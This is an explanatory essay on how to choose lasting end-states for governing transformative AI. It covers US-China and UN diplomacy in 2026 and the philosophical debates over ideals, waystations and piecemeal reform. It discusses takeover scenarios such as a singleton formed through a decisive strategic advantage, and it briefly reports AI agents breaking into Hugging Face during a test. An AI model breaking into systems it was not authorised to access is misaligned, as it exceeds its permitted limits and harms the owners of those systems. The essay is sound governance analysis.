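# Defining Desirable End-States for the Governance of Transformative AI under Deep Uncertainty

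## What an end-state for AI governance is and why one is needed

AI governance means steering how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, institutions, treaties and shared norms. Most of it deals with questions about the next few years, such as which tests a company must run before it releases a model, or which chips an exporter may sell abroad. An end-state is the lasting arrangement of control, rules and power that a governance strategy aims to reach. Describing one means specifying who may build the most powerful systems, who can stop them, and what happens when a government or a company breaks the rules.

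Possible end-states differ widely. A single international body might run the most capable systems on everyone's behalf, many states and companies might develop AI below a common ceiling, or nobody might build systems past a certain point. An end-state is lasting in the same sense as a constitution, which can be amended but has no expiry date.

Suppose the United States and China agree to train no AI system above a certain size for ten years, and let inspectors check. The pause is a transitional regime, a temporary arrangement meant to lead to an end-state. When it expires, the two governments might make the ban permanent, pool their work in one laboratory, or license any developer who passes the same tests. If they have agreed on none of these, they will go back to racing, with chips that have improved for ten years, which hardly anyone wants. The pause has some value however it ends, because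 it gives researchers ten more years to work on safety. But much of its value, perhaps most, depends on what replaces it.

### Terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this definition concerns effects, a system could qualify by being cheap and widely used, even if it couldn't outthink the best human scientists. Superintelligence is defined by ability, as AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. President Trump, however, prefers "super intelligence", or SI, as a name for AI in general, and the White House said in September 2026 that China had agreed to use it too, as Berkowitz reported for Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An American official who promises to keep SI under human control may therefore mean ordinary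 AI software.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Solving it would not determine what the end-state should be, because a perfectly aligned superintelligence controlled by one government would do what that government intended, and everyone else would have to live with the result.

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. It matters to governance because inspectors can count chips and a few countries hold most of them. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, puts the American share at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at about 5 in his Korea Times opinion piece *AI race needs a brake pedal*.

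Deep uncertainty is a term from decision analysis, where researchers at the RAND Corporation did much to develop it. It describes a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, any of three things:

- **How actions lead to outcomes (the model).** If one country pulls far ahead in AI, does its lead deter war, or does it tempt a frightened rival to strike while it still can?
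- **How likely the outcomes are (the probabilities).** Miailhe cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that advanced AI could end humanity within thirty years. Other scientists put the risk far higher or far lower, and no record of past cases exists to decide between them.
- **How to value the outcomes (the values).** Somebody who fears extinction above all may accept a powerful world authority as the price of safety. Somebody who fears permanent tyranny may not.

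The usual way to make a hard choice is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. For the governance of transformative AI, the possible outcomes, their values and their probabilities are all in dispute.

### Where the question came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary. In a 2006 essay, *What is a Singleton?*, he described a world order with one decision-making authority at the top that can block any challenge to itself. He left its character open: a democratic world government would be a singleton, and so would a dictatorship, or a machine in charge of everyone. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) added a way in which one might actually come about. The first project to build a superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals,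 and could use the lead to set up a singleton. If that is right, whoever builds first also settles what comes after, on purpose or by neglect. (Bostrom also considered worlds with several competing superintelligences, and was hardly more cheerful about those.)

Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the question into a research programme in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018). He divided the field into the technical landscape (what AI can do and when), AI politics (how states, companies and researchers compete and bargain), and ideal governance. Under ideal governance, he asked what humanity would choose to build if it could cooperate well enough, temporarily setting aside whether it would. Separating these questions is useful because a negotiator who knows only what is feasible cannot tell a good compromise from a bad one.

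Much of the field's effort since then has gone into nearer-term work such as testing models before release. Proposals that describe an end-state have recently reappeared, including *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which agreed limits are backed up by each side's ability to destroy the other's data centres.

### Why it is pressing in late 2026

When Bostrom wrote, superintelligence was a thought experiment. The leading laboratories now say they are on course to build it, and AI systems write most of these laboratories' code and do a growing share of their research, so each generation of models helps produce the next. Companies and politicians have begun to discuss limits publicly. OpenAI proposed in November that superintelligence should stay within evolving limits relative to people, and some members of the US Congress want an outright ban. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control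 of military SI*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay the same month that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than people. He asked researchers to leave the "default path".

Concern had grown after an accident in the summer, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test run by OpenAI. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, as Aguirre recounts in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026). Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls, and he calls for a halt to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The worry behind that demand matters for end-states because,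 if the time between generations of AI keeps shrinking, a lasting distribution of power could take shape before any government has discussed whether it wants it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, began talks on AI before the present US administration took office. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue in November 2023, and officials held its first round in Geneva in May 2024, according to an account from Fudan University. In November 2024, Miailhe notes, the two governments also agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI.

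Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Beijing meeting, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Both governments left the contest over technology itself out of their published accounts, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

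The firmest result so far came in September, when the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a session due by November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The announcement had little detail, and Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed a lead over China of at least a year.

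In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Neither government appears to have announced since then that the November session took place.

Trump and Xi's talks in Shenzhen on 19 November produced spoken commitments on AI but no text that both sides have published. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human being involved (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks contains this pledge.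 According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that it always stays under human control. This is broader than the pledge Bessent described, and it is consistent with his account but doesn't confirm it. Neither government has explained how it would carry out the pledge or check the other's compliance, as TechRadar pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

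Trump went further on his return and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when negotiators would draft them, KJZZ reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement was still a change, because in September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails. The two countries kept competing in the meantime. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened the rules on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

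The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their militaries are still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. In early December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that Washington wanted "strategic stability" with China while insisting on a favourable balance of power in the region, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Xi has used the phrase too. It comes from nuclear arms control, where it has a fairly exact meaning, but both men used it to describe relations in general.

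### What the United Nations has agreed

UN members have so far created bodies to study and discuss AI, but none with the power to restrain anyone. In 2025 the General Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the European Union's speaker welcomed the consensus behind them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. That consensus had ended by February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate argued that the UN should not dictate AI governance, the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Ο ΟΗΕ διορίζει σαράντα διεθνείς επιστήμονες για την AI* (2026).

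The nearest thing to a proposed end-state in current diplomacy is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. Its 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, ask UN members to explore founding an international body that would set standards, make it possible to verify compliance, and convene governments when AI systems pass certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed at its launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight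 of frontier AI models* (2026).

In the Security Council that month, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China's called for restrictions and close cooperation. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also accused some major powers of trying to preserve their superiority through monopoly, the Russian site CNews reported in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). In late November, a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). China voted for it. Some supporters of oversight opposed the draft. Norway, which had just launched the call for a new institution, voted against it, and Canada described its objections as mainly procedural. The full Assembly takes up the draft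 in December.

### Could the destination wait?

Almost everyone in AI diplomacy endorses human control of AI, but they disagree about which humans should have control and under what rules. The principle rules out very little, because it would be met if the American president alone commanded the most powerful systems, if the Chinese Communist Party did, or if an international agency did.

Miailhe offers a reason to postpone that quarrel. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, but it gave governments common definitions and a forum for comparing data. The binding Montreal Protocol followed two years later, after researchers had published the discovery of the ozone hole. AI diplomacy could likewise start with shared definitions and voluntary steps, and add rules once the evidence is undeniable.

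Some measures surely don't need an agreed end-state. An incident channel is useful on the way to almost any of them, and it would be foolish to delay it until everyone agrees on one. But the governments that met in Vienna agreed that they wanted an ozone layer, and lacked evidence and a willingness to pay. In AI the aim is contested, and some first steps favour one end-state over another. A freeze on compute signed today would preserve something like the American 75 per cent share, so a Chinese negotiator would want to know what the freeze leads to before accepting it. Trump has the opposite suspicion, that those who ask for a slowdown want to cancel an American lead. The harder a measure is to reverse, the more its proponents need to be able to say which end-state it leads to.

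### The order of the work

The first step in defining an end-state is to choose the kind of target. It could be a full picture of a good final world, an intermediate condition from which many good futures remain reachable, or no distant target at all, only the repair of the worst dangers one after another. The next step is to choose criteria for judging governance arrangements. It is safer to do this before considering any particular arrangement, because people easily find criteria that favour the one they already like.

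Candidate end-states need enough detail to be tested. "International control of AI" is too vague to test, but a proposal for an agency can be tested if it specifies the agency's budget, its powers and how it would respond to a member that cheats. The main test is whether the arrangement would hold, which depends on whether any party could gain by secretly breaking the rules or by attacking first. Nuclear strategists have studied such questions for decades, and their concepts partly apply to AI. Several candidates may pass, and someone then has to compare them without agreed probabilities. The chosen arrangement may still turn out to be a mistake, so its designers also have to decide who can review it, how to amend it, and on what terms a party may leave.

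## Choosing between a final ideal, a waystation and step-by-step repair

The three kinds of target differ in how far ahead they are set. A final ideal is the best society, a waystation is an intermediate condition that keeps good futures open, and step-by-step repair aims to fix only the worst present problem. Philosophers argued over ideals and repair long before AI was a concern, and much of what they said applies here.

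### Popper against blueprints

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Utopia and Violence* (1948) that Utopianism is self-defeating. He used the term for the reasoning that a government must know its aim to act rationally, and so should work out what the ideal state looks like before planning a route there.

He starts from the claim that science cannot settle ultimate ends. Physics can show how to build an atomic bomb, but not whether anyone ought to. People with rival blueprints therefore have no agreed way to end their quarrel, which comes to resemble one between religions. Anyone who wants to carry out a blueprint has to convert the rivals or crush them. The problem gets worse over time, because an ideal society takes long to build and the upheaval changes what people want. If the aim changes halfway, earlier sacrifices may turn out to have led in the wrong direction, and the only sure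 way to keep the aim fixed is to suppress criticism of it.

Popper's alternative was to fight concrete evils such as poverty and disease by direct means. He thought people could agree on these evils much more easily than on an ideal, because they suffer them or meet others who do. He had nothing against large institutions, which weakens any attempt to cite him against an international AI agency. He wrote that an international court and police force could work as well against aggression as national ones do against crime.

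Another of Popper's arguments applies even more directly to AI. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarises it, nobody can forecast the general course of history, because it depends on what people come to know, and nobody can know today what they will only discover later. Advanced AI is largely a means of making discoveries, so a detailed blueprint for a society with superintelligence is a guess about things no one has found out yet.

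But Popper's case for repair relies on evils that people can already see, and human extinction isn't one of them. If one official puts the risk at 1 per cent and another at 20 per cent, they have no shared experience to appeal to, and may be about as far from agreement as two people with rival utopias.

### Sen and Gaus on doing without an ideal

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can recognise an improvement without knowing what a perfect society would look like. Someone choosing between a Picasso and a Dalí isn't helped by knowing that the Mona Lisa is the best painting in the world. The option closest to the ideal may also not be the best one available. A person who likes red wine best may prefer white to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is closer to red. The campaigners who abolished slavery did not first have to agree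 on what perfect justice would require.

Diplomats can use Sen's approach for measures like the incident channel, which is better than no channel whatever comes later. The approach is harder to apply to options that differ mainly in what they lead to. For example, a ten-year freeze on compute and a register of large data centres might do equally well in their first year.

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the political philosopher Gerald Gaus argued that an ideal adds a direction to comparisons like Sen's, but that following this direction can require sacrifices. Gaus (2018) restated the argument with a small example. A society has to organise four things, namely public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs, and can leave each to the market, to officials or to a vote. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible arrangements, and ten such domains would give 59,049. The society's reformers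 are market socialists who score its present justice at 50 and their ideal at 100. The table lists five of the 81 arrangements in the order in which the reformers see them, with the ideal at the bottom.

| Position | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step away from the ideal | officials | market | officials | market | 60 |
| Today | officials | market | market | market | 50 |
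| One step towards it | vote | market | market | market | 40 |
| Two steps towards it | vote | market | officials | market | unknown |
| The ideal | vote | market | vote | vote | 100 |

Putting public goods to a vote brings the institutions closer to the ideal, but while the market still sets incomes, the rich can dominate the vote, and justice falls to 40. Letting officials set incomes raises justice to 60, but on the reformers' map it leads away from self-government and towards rule by experts. The reformers can therefore take a sure gain nearby that leads away from the ideal, or accept a sure loss to pursue it. Gaus called this dilemma The Choice. It arises because the four domains interact. If each domain's contribution to the score were independent of the others, the reformers could adopt the ideal's institutions one at a time, in any order, without ever lowering the score.

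Gaus doesn't calculate how confident the reformers would have to be to set out anyway, but his numbers allow a rough estimate. Suppose they look ten decades ahead, and the journey takes two decades at a score of 40. After that they get the 100 they hoped for or, if they have misjudged how the ideal would work, 30. The local improvement gives 60 in every decade, or 600 in all. The journey gives 80 over the first two decades, plus eight times the score they reach at the end. The expected totals are equal when the ideal has a 50 per cent chance of working as hoped, since the average score at the end is then 65, and 80 + 8 × 65 = 600.

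Nobody in the example can supply that probability. Gaus held that people can attach useful probabilities only to arrangements close to their own, which are the ones their social science studies, and he expected the ideal to look different once anyone got nearer. In a blunter essay from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, a writer once guided by the ideal of a stateless society now thinks that anyone who bets on a pure political ideal is probably wrong, however confident they feel.

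AI governance is rugged in the same way. A ceiling on training compute, combined with inspections to check it and penalties for cheating, might be far better than the present situation, but the ceiling alone could easily be worse, since it would hold back only those who obeyed it.

The order of the rows depends on the reformer's perspective, however. Reformers who regard officially set incomes as halfway to democratic ones would count the step to 60 as progress and face no dilemma. Gaus concluded that people with different maps can sometimes help each other out of dead ends. Some arguments in AI diplomacy are about which map is right, for instance whether an incident channel between Washington and Beijing leads towards international control or substitutes for it.

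### Viatopia and the long reflection

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) describes a target he calls viatopia, a society on course for a future close to the best possible one, even though it has not yet settled what that future is. He compares this to a lost traveller climbing to higher ground to look around. William MacAskill is a philosopher at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence.

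MacAskill builds on John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which a rational person wants whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's provisional list for whole societies consists of material abundance, scientific and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. To help a society choose its direction, he adds that it should keep a wide variety of futures open and encourage people to reflect on their values. Its debates should let better arguments win over time, its decisions should give people as much as possible of what they value, and it should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

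The idea grew out of the long reflection, which MacAskill and Toby Ord, another philosopher, had promoted earlier. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argued that humanity should first reach existential security, a condition in which the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment is very low and stays low. It should then take its time to work out what future would be best, and only after that start to build it. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one of several possible viatopias. Another might be Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue rival visions and anyone may leave. MacAskill has also dropped the assumption that the reflection must be long, because superintelligent AI might help people finish it quickly.

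In a footnote he defines viatopia exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. The best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go from here, and the probabilities are those a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

If the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and extinction 0, a society with a 55 per cent chance of the first and a 45 per cent chance of the second has an expected value of 55, so it counts as a viatopia under the main definition. A society that is certain to remain free, peaceful and comfortable, at a value of 45, does not. Most people would choose the safe society, and hopefully most governments would too. For ethical views that reject this kind of arithmetic, MacAskill offers another version, which requires a very high probability of a near-best future. That version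 would exclude the gamble, as would his list, which includes a very low risk of catastrophe. A government would do better to aim at the list than at the main definition.

### A target with a route attached

Describing a better state does not explain how to reach it. Convergence Analysis, a research group, proposed in 2024 that AI governance should work from a "theory of victory", a military term for an endgame and a strategy that reaches it. The group compares this to a chess player learning one good opening system instead of memorising every trap.

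The endgame must bring existential security from AI and leave humanity able to change course, so a safe but mediocre world that nobody could ever alter would fail. A 1 per cent chance of extinction each year adds up to 63 per cent over a century, so Convergence Analysis wants an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. The lower end of that range seems too lenient. If the risk is constant, an expected 500 years means a 0.2 per cent risk each year and about 18 per cent over a century. Five thousand years lowers the risk over a century to about 2 per cent. The group notes that, by this standard, the world has never reached existential security from nuclear weapons, because mutual deterrence works only as long as the nuclear powers behave more or less rationally.

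The strategy has to be plausible and prescribe action, so hoping that AI research hits a natural barrier would be an endgame with no strategy. The endgame and strategy together must also work across many scenarios, which differ in how soon transformative AI arrives, how fast it improves and how hard it is to make safe. The group offers three candidates without choosing between them: a worldwide moratorium on the most dangerous development, a single AI-backed authority that enforces the rules, and a policy of keeping defensive technology ahead of offensive technology.

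Probably no single plan works in every scenario, and Convergence Analysis accepts that a robust theory may be a set of conditionals that recommend different endgames in different scenarios. But rivals must be able to recognise when each condition is met. "If alignment proves hard, keep the moratorium" is useless until the parties have agreed on what evidence would show that alignment is hard, and they will find it easier to agree before the evidence favours one of them. In the meantime, Convergence Analysis would back measures that serve several theories, such as building up the organisations that do AI governance. If few such measures exist, it would commit to one theory or a few compatible ones.

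### Can repair keep up?

MacAskill argues that step-by-step repair, which he also calls protopianism after the futurist Kevin Kelly, cannot set priorities. He expects many huge problems to arrive together during the transition to superintelligence, and he thinks repair gives governments no way to decide, for example, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for safety. A commenter on his essay, signing as Simon, asked for cases where repair and viatopia would recommend different actions.

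MacAskill answered the same challenge on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He said a utopian might train an AI to follow a favourite moral theory and hand the world over to it. A protopian, who favours step-by-step repair, would see people dying now and might race ahead with AI to save them. Someone aiming at viatopia would accept some delay in AI's benefits to avoid locking in a bad future. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that if AI might soon kill everyone, that is a near-term problem too, and protopians could put it first. MacAskill replied that the danger is harder to assess than present suffering, and that protopianism offers no way to rank the two.

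The reply is a little unfair to Popper, who told reformers to choose the most urgent evil and so expected them to rank evils. A more serious weakness of repair is that it relies on learning from mistakes, which works only when they are visible and small enough to undo. If a legislature needs two years to notice a problem and pass a law, while developers release a new generation of models every six months, the law will apply to systems four generations newer than the ones that prompted it. Some mistakes also can't be undone. Nobody can recall the weights of a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied them, and a regime that uses AI to make itself unremovable will not allow a review of its rule.

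A cautious repairer can put irreversible dangers first and prefer steps that can be undone, but this in effect adopts the part of a waystation concerned with low risk and open futures. Another adjustment follows Gaus's example of a manufacturer that assigns most of its research teams to improving the present product and a few to trying something radical. Charbel Raphael, a commenter on viatopia, wants a similar mixture, with local experiments, a budget for the most pressing problems and the waystation as a shared direction. This mixture suits schools and tax systems much better than the most powerful AI, where one careless experiment could harm everyone outside it.

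### Does a waystation smuggle in contested values?

A waystation does contain some value judgements. MacAskill wants debates in which better arguments win, but Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Dai thinks the problem may need a breakthrough in understanding how to reason about values, one convincing enough that everybody accepts it. MacAskill describes religious believers who would regard reflection on their faith as a danger to it. To them, an arrangement that encourages everyone to reflect is partisan. Even keeping futures open is a value judgement to someone who thinks that certain futures, such as one populated mainly by digital minds, are abominations that humanity should rule out now.

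David Mathers asked why people who are so bad at describing utopia would be any better at describing viatopia. The best answer is that agreeing on a procedure is often easier than agreeing on an outcome. In the interview, Wiblin compared viatopia to a constitutional convention, and MacAskill took up the American one, which fixed a set of procedures and left most of the country's future open. It is a good example, but it also shows that a set of procedures can include many contested decisions about substance. The delegates protected the slave trade until 1808, barred any amendment on the point before then, and let the slave states count three-fifths of their slaves towards seats in Congress.

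The dispute that matters most for AI is over who should hold power. Mathers noticed that the essay did not mention concentration of power, and in the interview a month later MacAskill put the distribution of power first among his questions for designing a viatopia. He favours spreading it widely. He argues that a single ruler would probably hold mistaken moral views, and that people who rise to absolute power are seldom inclined to correct such views. But he acknowledges that many people who worry about extinction want power held by one actor or very few, because each additional developer adds another chance of disaster.

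His position also depends on a debatable claim in ethics, that the best futures are a narrow target. If a good future needs little more than freedom, health and the end of poverty, he says, viatopia isn't very interesting, because humanity will probably pass through it anyway. If the target is narrow, people must either converge on the right values or trade, and he prefers trade. Those who care about the Earth could keep it, those who want as many happy lives as possible could settle other star systems, and both might get almost everything they want. He doubts that trade would work as well between two groups that each want all the resources for different ideas of happiness. His biggest worry is extortion, in which someone threatens harm unless others give them what they want.

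A waystation is not neutral, but it requires less agreement than an ideal does, which helps when the parties include governments that will never share a picture of the good society. How much less depends on the conditions it includes. Almost every government wants a low risk of catastrophe, but the Chinese Communist Party is unlikely to want a process of debate that could end its rule.

### Markets, evolution and buy-in

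Simon also thought MacAskill was too quick to dismiss markets. He proposed that governments prevent any one company from monopolising superintelligence, tax harmful side effects, and let competition find the good future. He cited the welfare theorems of economics, which he took to show that markets without failures maximise social welfare. Ord corrected him in the same discussion. The first theorem shows only that nobody can gain without someone else losing, which would also be true of a world with one person in bliss and eight billion in misery. The second shows that markets can reach a socially best outcome if a government first redistributes wealth, perhaps radically, in which case the result depends mostly on the redistribution. Simon agreed that transfers matter and kept the more modest hypothesis that existing institutions for tax and competition might scale up. That may be right, but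 it requires a state strong enough to break up or tax the owners of superintelligence, so the question of who controls the most powerful systems still arises before the market can start.

His evolutionary suggestion was to keep many kinds of civilisation, let them vary, and set up selection so that those whose people fare well succeed. Left alone, selection favours whatever helps a society spread, which could be military strength or a large population. In *Viatopia and Buy-In*, Arel (2025), a supporter of viatopia, lists reproductive pressure among the obstacles to lasting moral progress. Somebody would have to keep selection tied to welfare, against the interests of the societies that would otherwise win.

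Arel mainly asks whether anyone would agree to a viatopia. He thinks it would be difficult to persuade people to postpone large, irreversible changes until humanity has reflected, and then to get humanity to act on what the reflection finds. He hopes abundance will help with both, since most people are content with enough. That seems plausible for consumers but less so for states, because a government that fears its rival will still fear it when its own citizens are comfortable. A reader of Forethought's newsletter was harsher, and called the idea that "we" could reach a useful consensus a utopia in itself.

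Tristan Katz worried that talk of a good society after superintelligence might persuade people to hurry towards it, when the priority should be to delay until the transition is safe. Another reader, Jonas Hallgren, answered that people act more readily on a positive picture than on a prohibition. Katz's point is a stronger objection to promoting the concept carelessly than to the concept itself, since a waystation can include a long delay. Convergence Analysis lists a moratorium as one of its endgames.

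### When a target is too specific or too vague

A target is too specific if it no longer makes sense when one forecast fails, such as the forecast that training powerful AI will always need data centres large enough for inspectors to find. Another sign, from Popper, is that its supporters start to treat people who change their minds as obstacles. A third, from Gaus's example, is that people must keep accepting definite losses now in return for a benefit that nobody can check.

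Vagueness is harder to notice because vague targets, such as human control of AI, are popular. Two signs of a vague target are that governments can all endorse it while disagreeing on every practical question, and that nobody can describe what missing it would look like.

A simple way to test a target is to check whether it helps settle a real decision. A ten-year freeze on compute between the United States and China would need a rule for whether it lapses or continues if they cannot agree on a successor. The goal of "beneficial AI" doesn't settle this. A complete blueprint of the good society might, but only for people who accept the blueprint. A government that cared only about existential security would probably let the freeze continue. One that also wanted power widely spread might hesitate, since the freeze would prolong the American lead in chips. It would have to rank the two aims,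 or set a minimum for each, before its negotiators knew what to ask for.

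## Setting the criteria an end-state must meet

The parties should write their criteria before they look at any candidate end-state, so that nobody can pick criteria to suit a favourite, and preferably before they know which country will be ahead when the rules take effect.

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill lists what a project should achieve before describing one. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Roughly in order of importance, the project should be politically feasible, hold at least a short monopoly on AGI so that it can slow down at dangerous moments, keep any single country from controlling superintelligence, benefit the countries left outside, and avoid locking in major decisions.

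MacAskill also thinks that most of the gains come from the monopoly and from stopping the leading country's slide into dictatorship. Feasibility comes first on the list for a different reason, presumably that a project nobody will join achieves nothing. Applying that criterion last would be safer, because he allows for a sudden change in political sentiment, and a candidate that fails today only for lack of support should remain under consideration.

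### Directions instead of one ideal

People with different politics will not agree on how much each criterion should count. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) looked for conclusions that such people could still share. Their "vector field" approach represents each political position as a point with an arrow showing how someone who holds that position should shift if superintelligence is coming.

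Let X be the emphasis a person now gives to an objective, such as economic equality, and Y the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. Then f<sub>Y</sub>(X) is the emphasis that person should give the objective in those circumstances. In the simplest case, f adds a fixed amount. If a libertarian rates equality at 2 out of 10 and a socialist rates it at 7, adding 2 moves them to 4 and 9. They are as far apart as before, but both can support a proposal that moves policy toward more equality. The function can also change what the objective means, because some kinds of inequality may stop mattering while others matter more.

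If every ideology needed its own adjustment, f would just be a list of separate adjustments. Bostrom and colleagues think there are enough common patterns to avoid this. They exclude patterns that nobody would want as a general rule. For example, if superintelligence gave two countries more reason to attack each other, "attack each other more" would describe the change in both countries' policies, but it would be a terrible rule.

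They sort their desiderata, or desirable qualities, into four groups.

| Group | Special features of the transition | Desiderata |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (the size of the gains) | vast technological opportunity, danger from AI, failures of global coordination, turbulence | expeditious progress, AI safety, conditional stabilisation, non-turbulence |
| Allocation (who gets wealth and power) | risk to everyone, reshuffling of fortunes, ignorance of who will win, extreme abundance | universal benefit, epsilon-magnanimity, continuity |
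| Population (which new beings exist) | digital minds that may have interests and can multiply quickly | prevention of mind crime, population policy |
| Process (how people decide) | unfamiliar and technical problems, a fast pace, the undermining of norms | wisdom and technical understanding, speed and decisiveness, adaptability |

Conditional stabilisation, a desideratum from the efficiency group, addresses the possibility that superintelligence will help someone invent a weapon that is cheap to build and able to destroy humanity. If a catastrophe would otherwise follow, somebody must be able to prevent it in time, perhaps by establishing a singleton, by intensive global surveillance, or by suppressing dangerous knowledge. The desideratum requires only that this option exist. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly argues that even governments that see no need to restrain AI today should keep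 the ability to do so, which they may lose if they allow the release of catastrophically dangerous systems.

Universal benefit, in the allocation group, rests on fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the risk from superintelligence, so she should share in the gains. Abundance would make this cheap. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5 per cent of world output could pay everyone $40,000 a year if output grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 level, which takes about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings would take about two centuries at that pace. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that, with human-level machines, the economy might double every year or even every month. A related idea, epsilon-magnanimity, is that in a world that rich, the main thing is to have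 some generosity rather than none.

The population group deals with digital minds, which their makers could copy in seconds. If each copy could vote, a rich faction could win an election by creating more voters. Democracies would then have to deny the vote to some persons, restrict the creation of new ones, or let political power go to whoever can afford the copies. Bostrom and colleagues want governments to settle such rules in advance. For example, each new being could receive a share of its creator's vote, so that their combined voting power stays the same.

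Bostrom and colleagues include speed and decisiveness among their process desiderata because a fast transition would call for institutions that can decide and act worldwide much sooner than a treaty normally allows. They also accept the capacity to slow AI down until ordinary procedures can keep up, so a pause would satisfy this desideratum as well as a powerful executive would.

The arrows favor some values and interests over others. Someone who thinks nobody should ever build superintelligence will reject expeditious progress. Continuity, which includes avoiding a large reshuffling of wealth and power, appeals more to those who already have them. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that people who are badly off would expect to gain if everyone swapped places at random. There is also no agreement on how much more important each desideratum becomes, so the arrows can't settle a conflict between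 two that both become more important.

### Conditions for ending the acute danger

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, starts from the premise that transformative AI would bring a period of acute risk, and he lists what must be true of the regime in charge for that period to end. By "regime" he means whatever institutions, human or artificial, control AI that could cause a catastrophe. It must be exclusive, keeping the technology from actors who would cause havoc with it. It must be benevolent, trying to secure a good future instead of pursuing cruel or short-sighted aims. It must be stable, so that nobody overthrows it and it doesn't degenerate. It must also succeed at alignment well enough that its own AI causes no disaster. He also wants society to be resilient enough to survive the accidents that happen anyway.

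Unlike the arrows, each of these conditions is either met or not, and a regime must meet all four. Solving alignment would meet only one, since a terrorist could still use a perfectly obedient AI to cause harm. If each condition independently had a 90 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be about 66 per cent.

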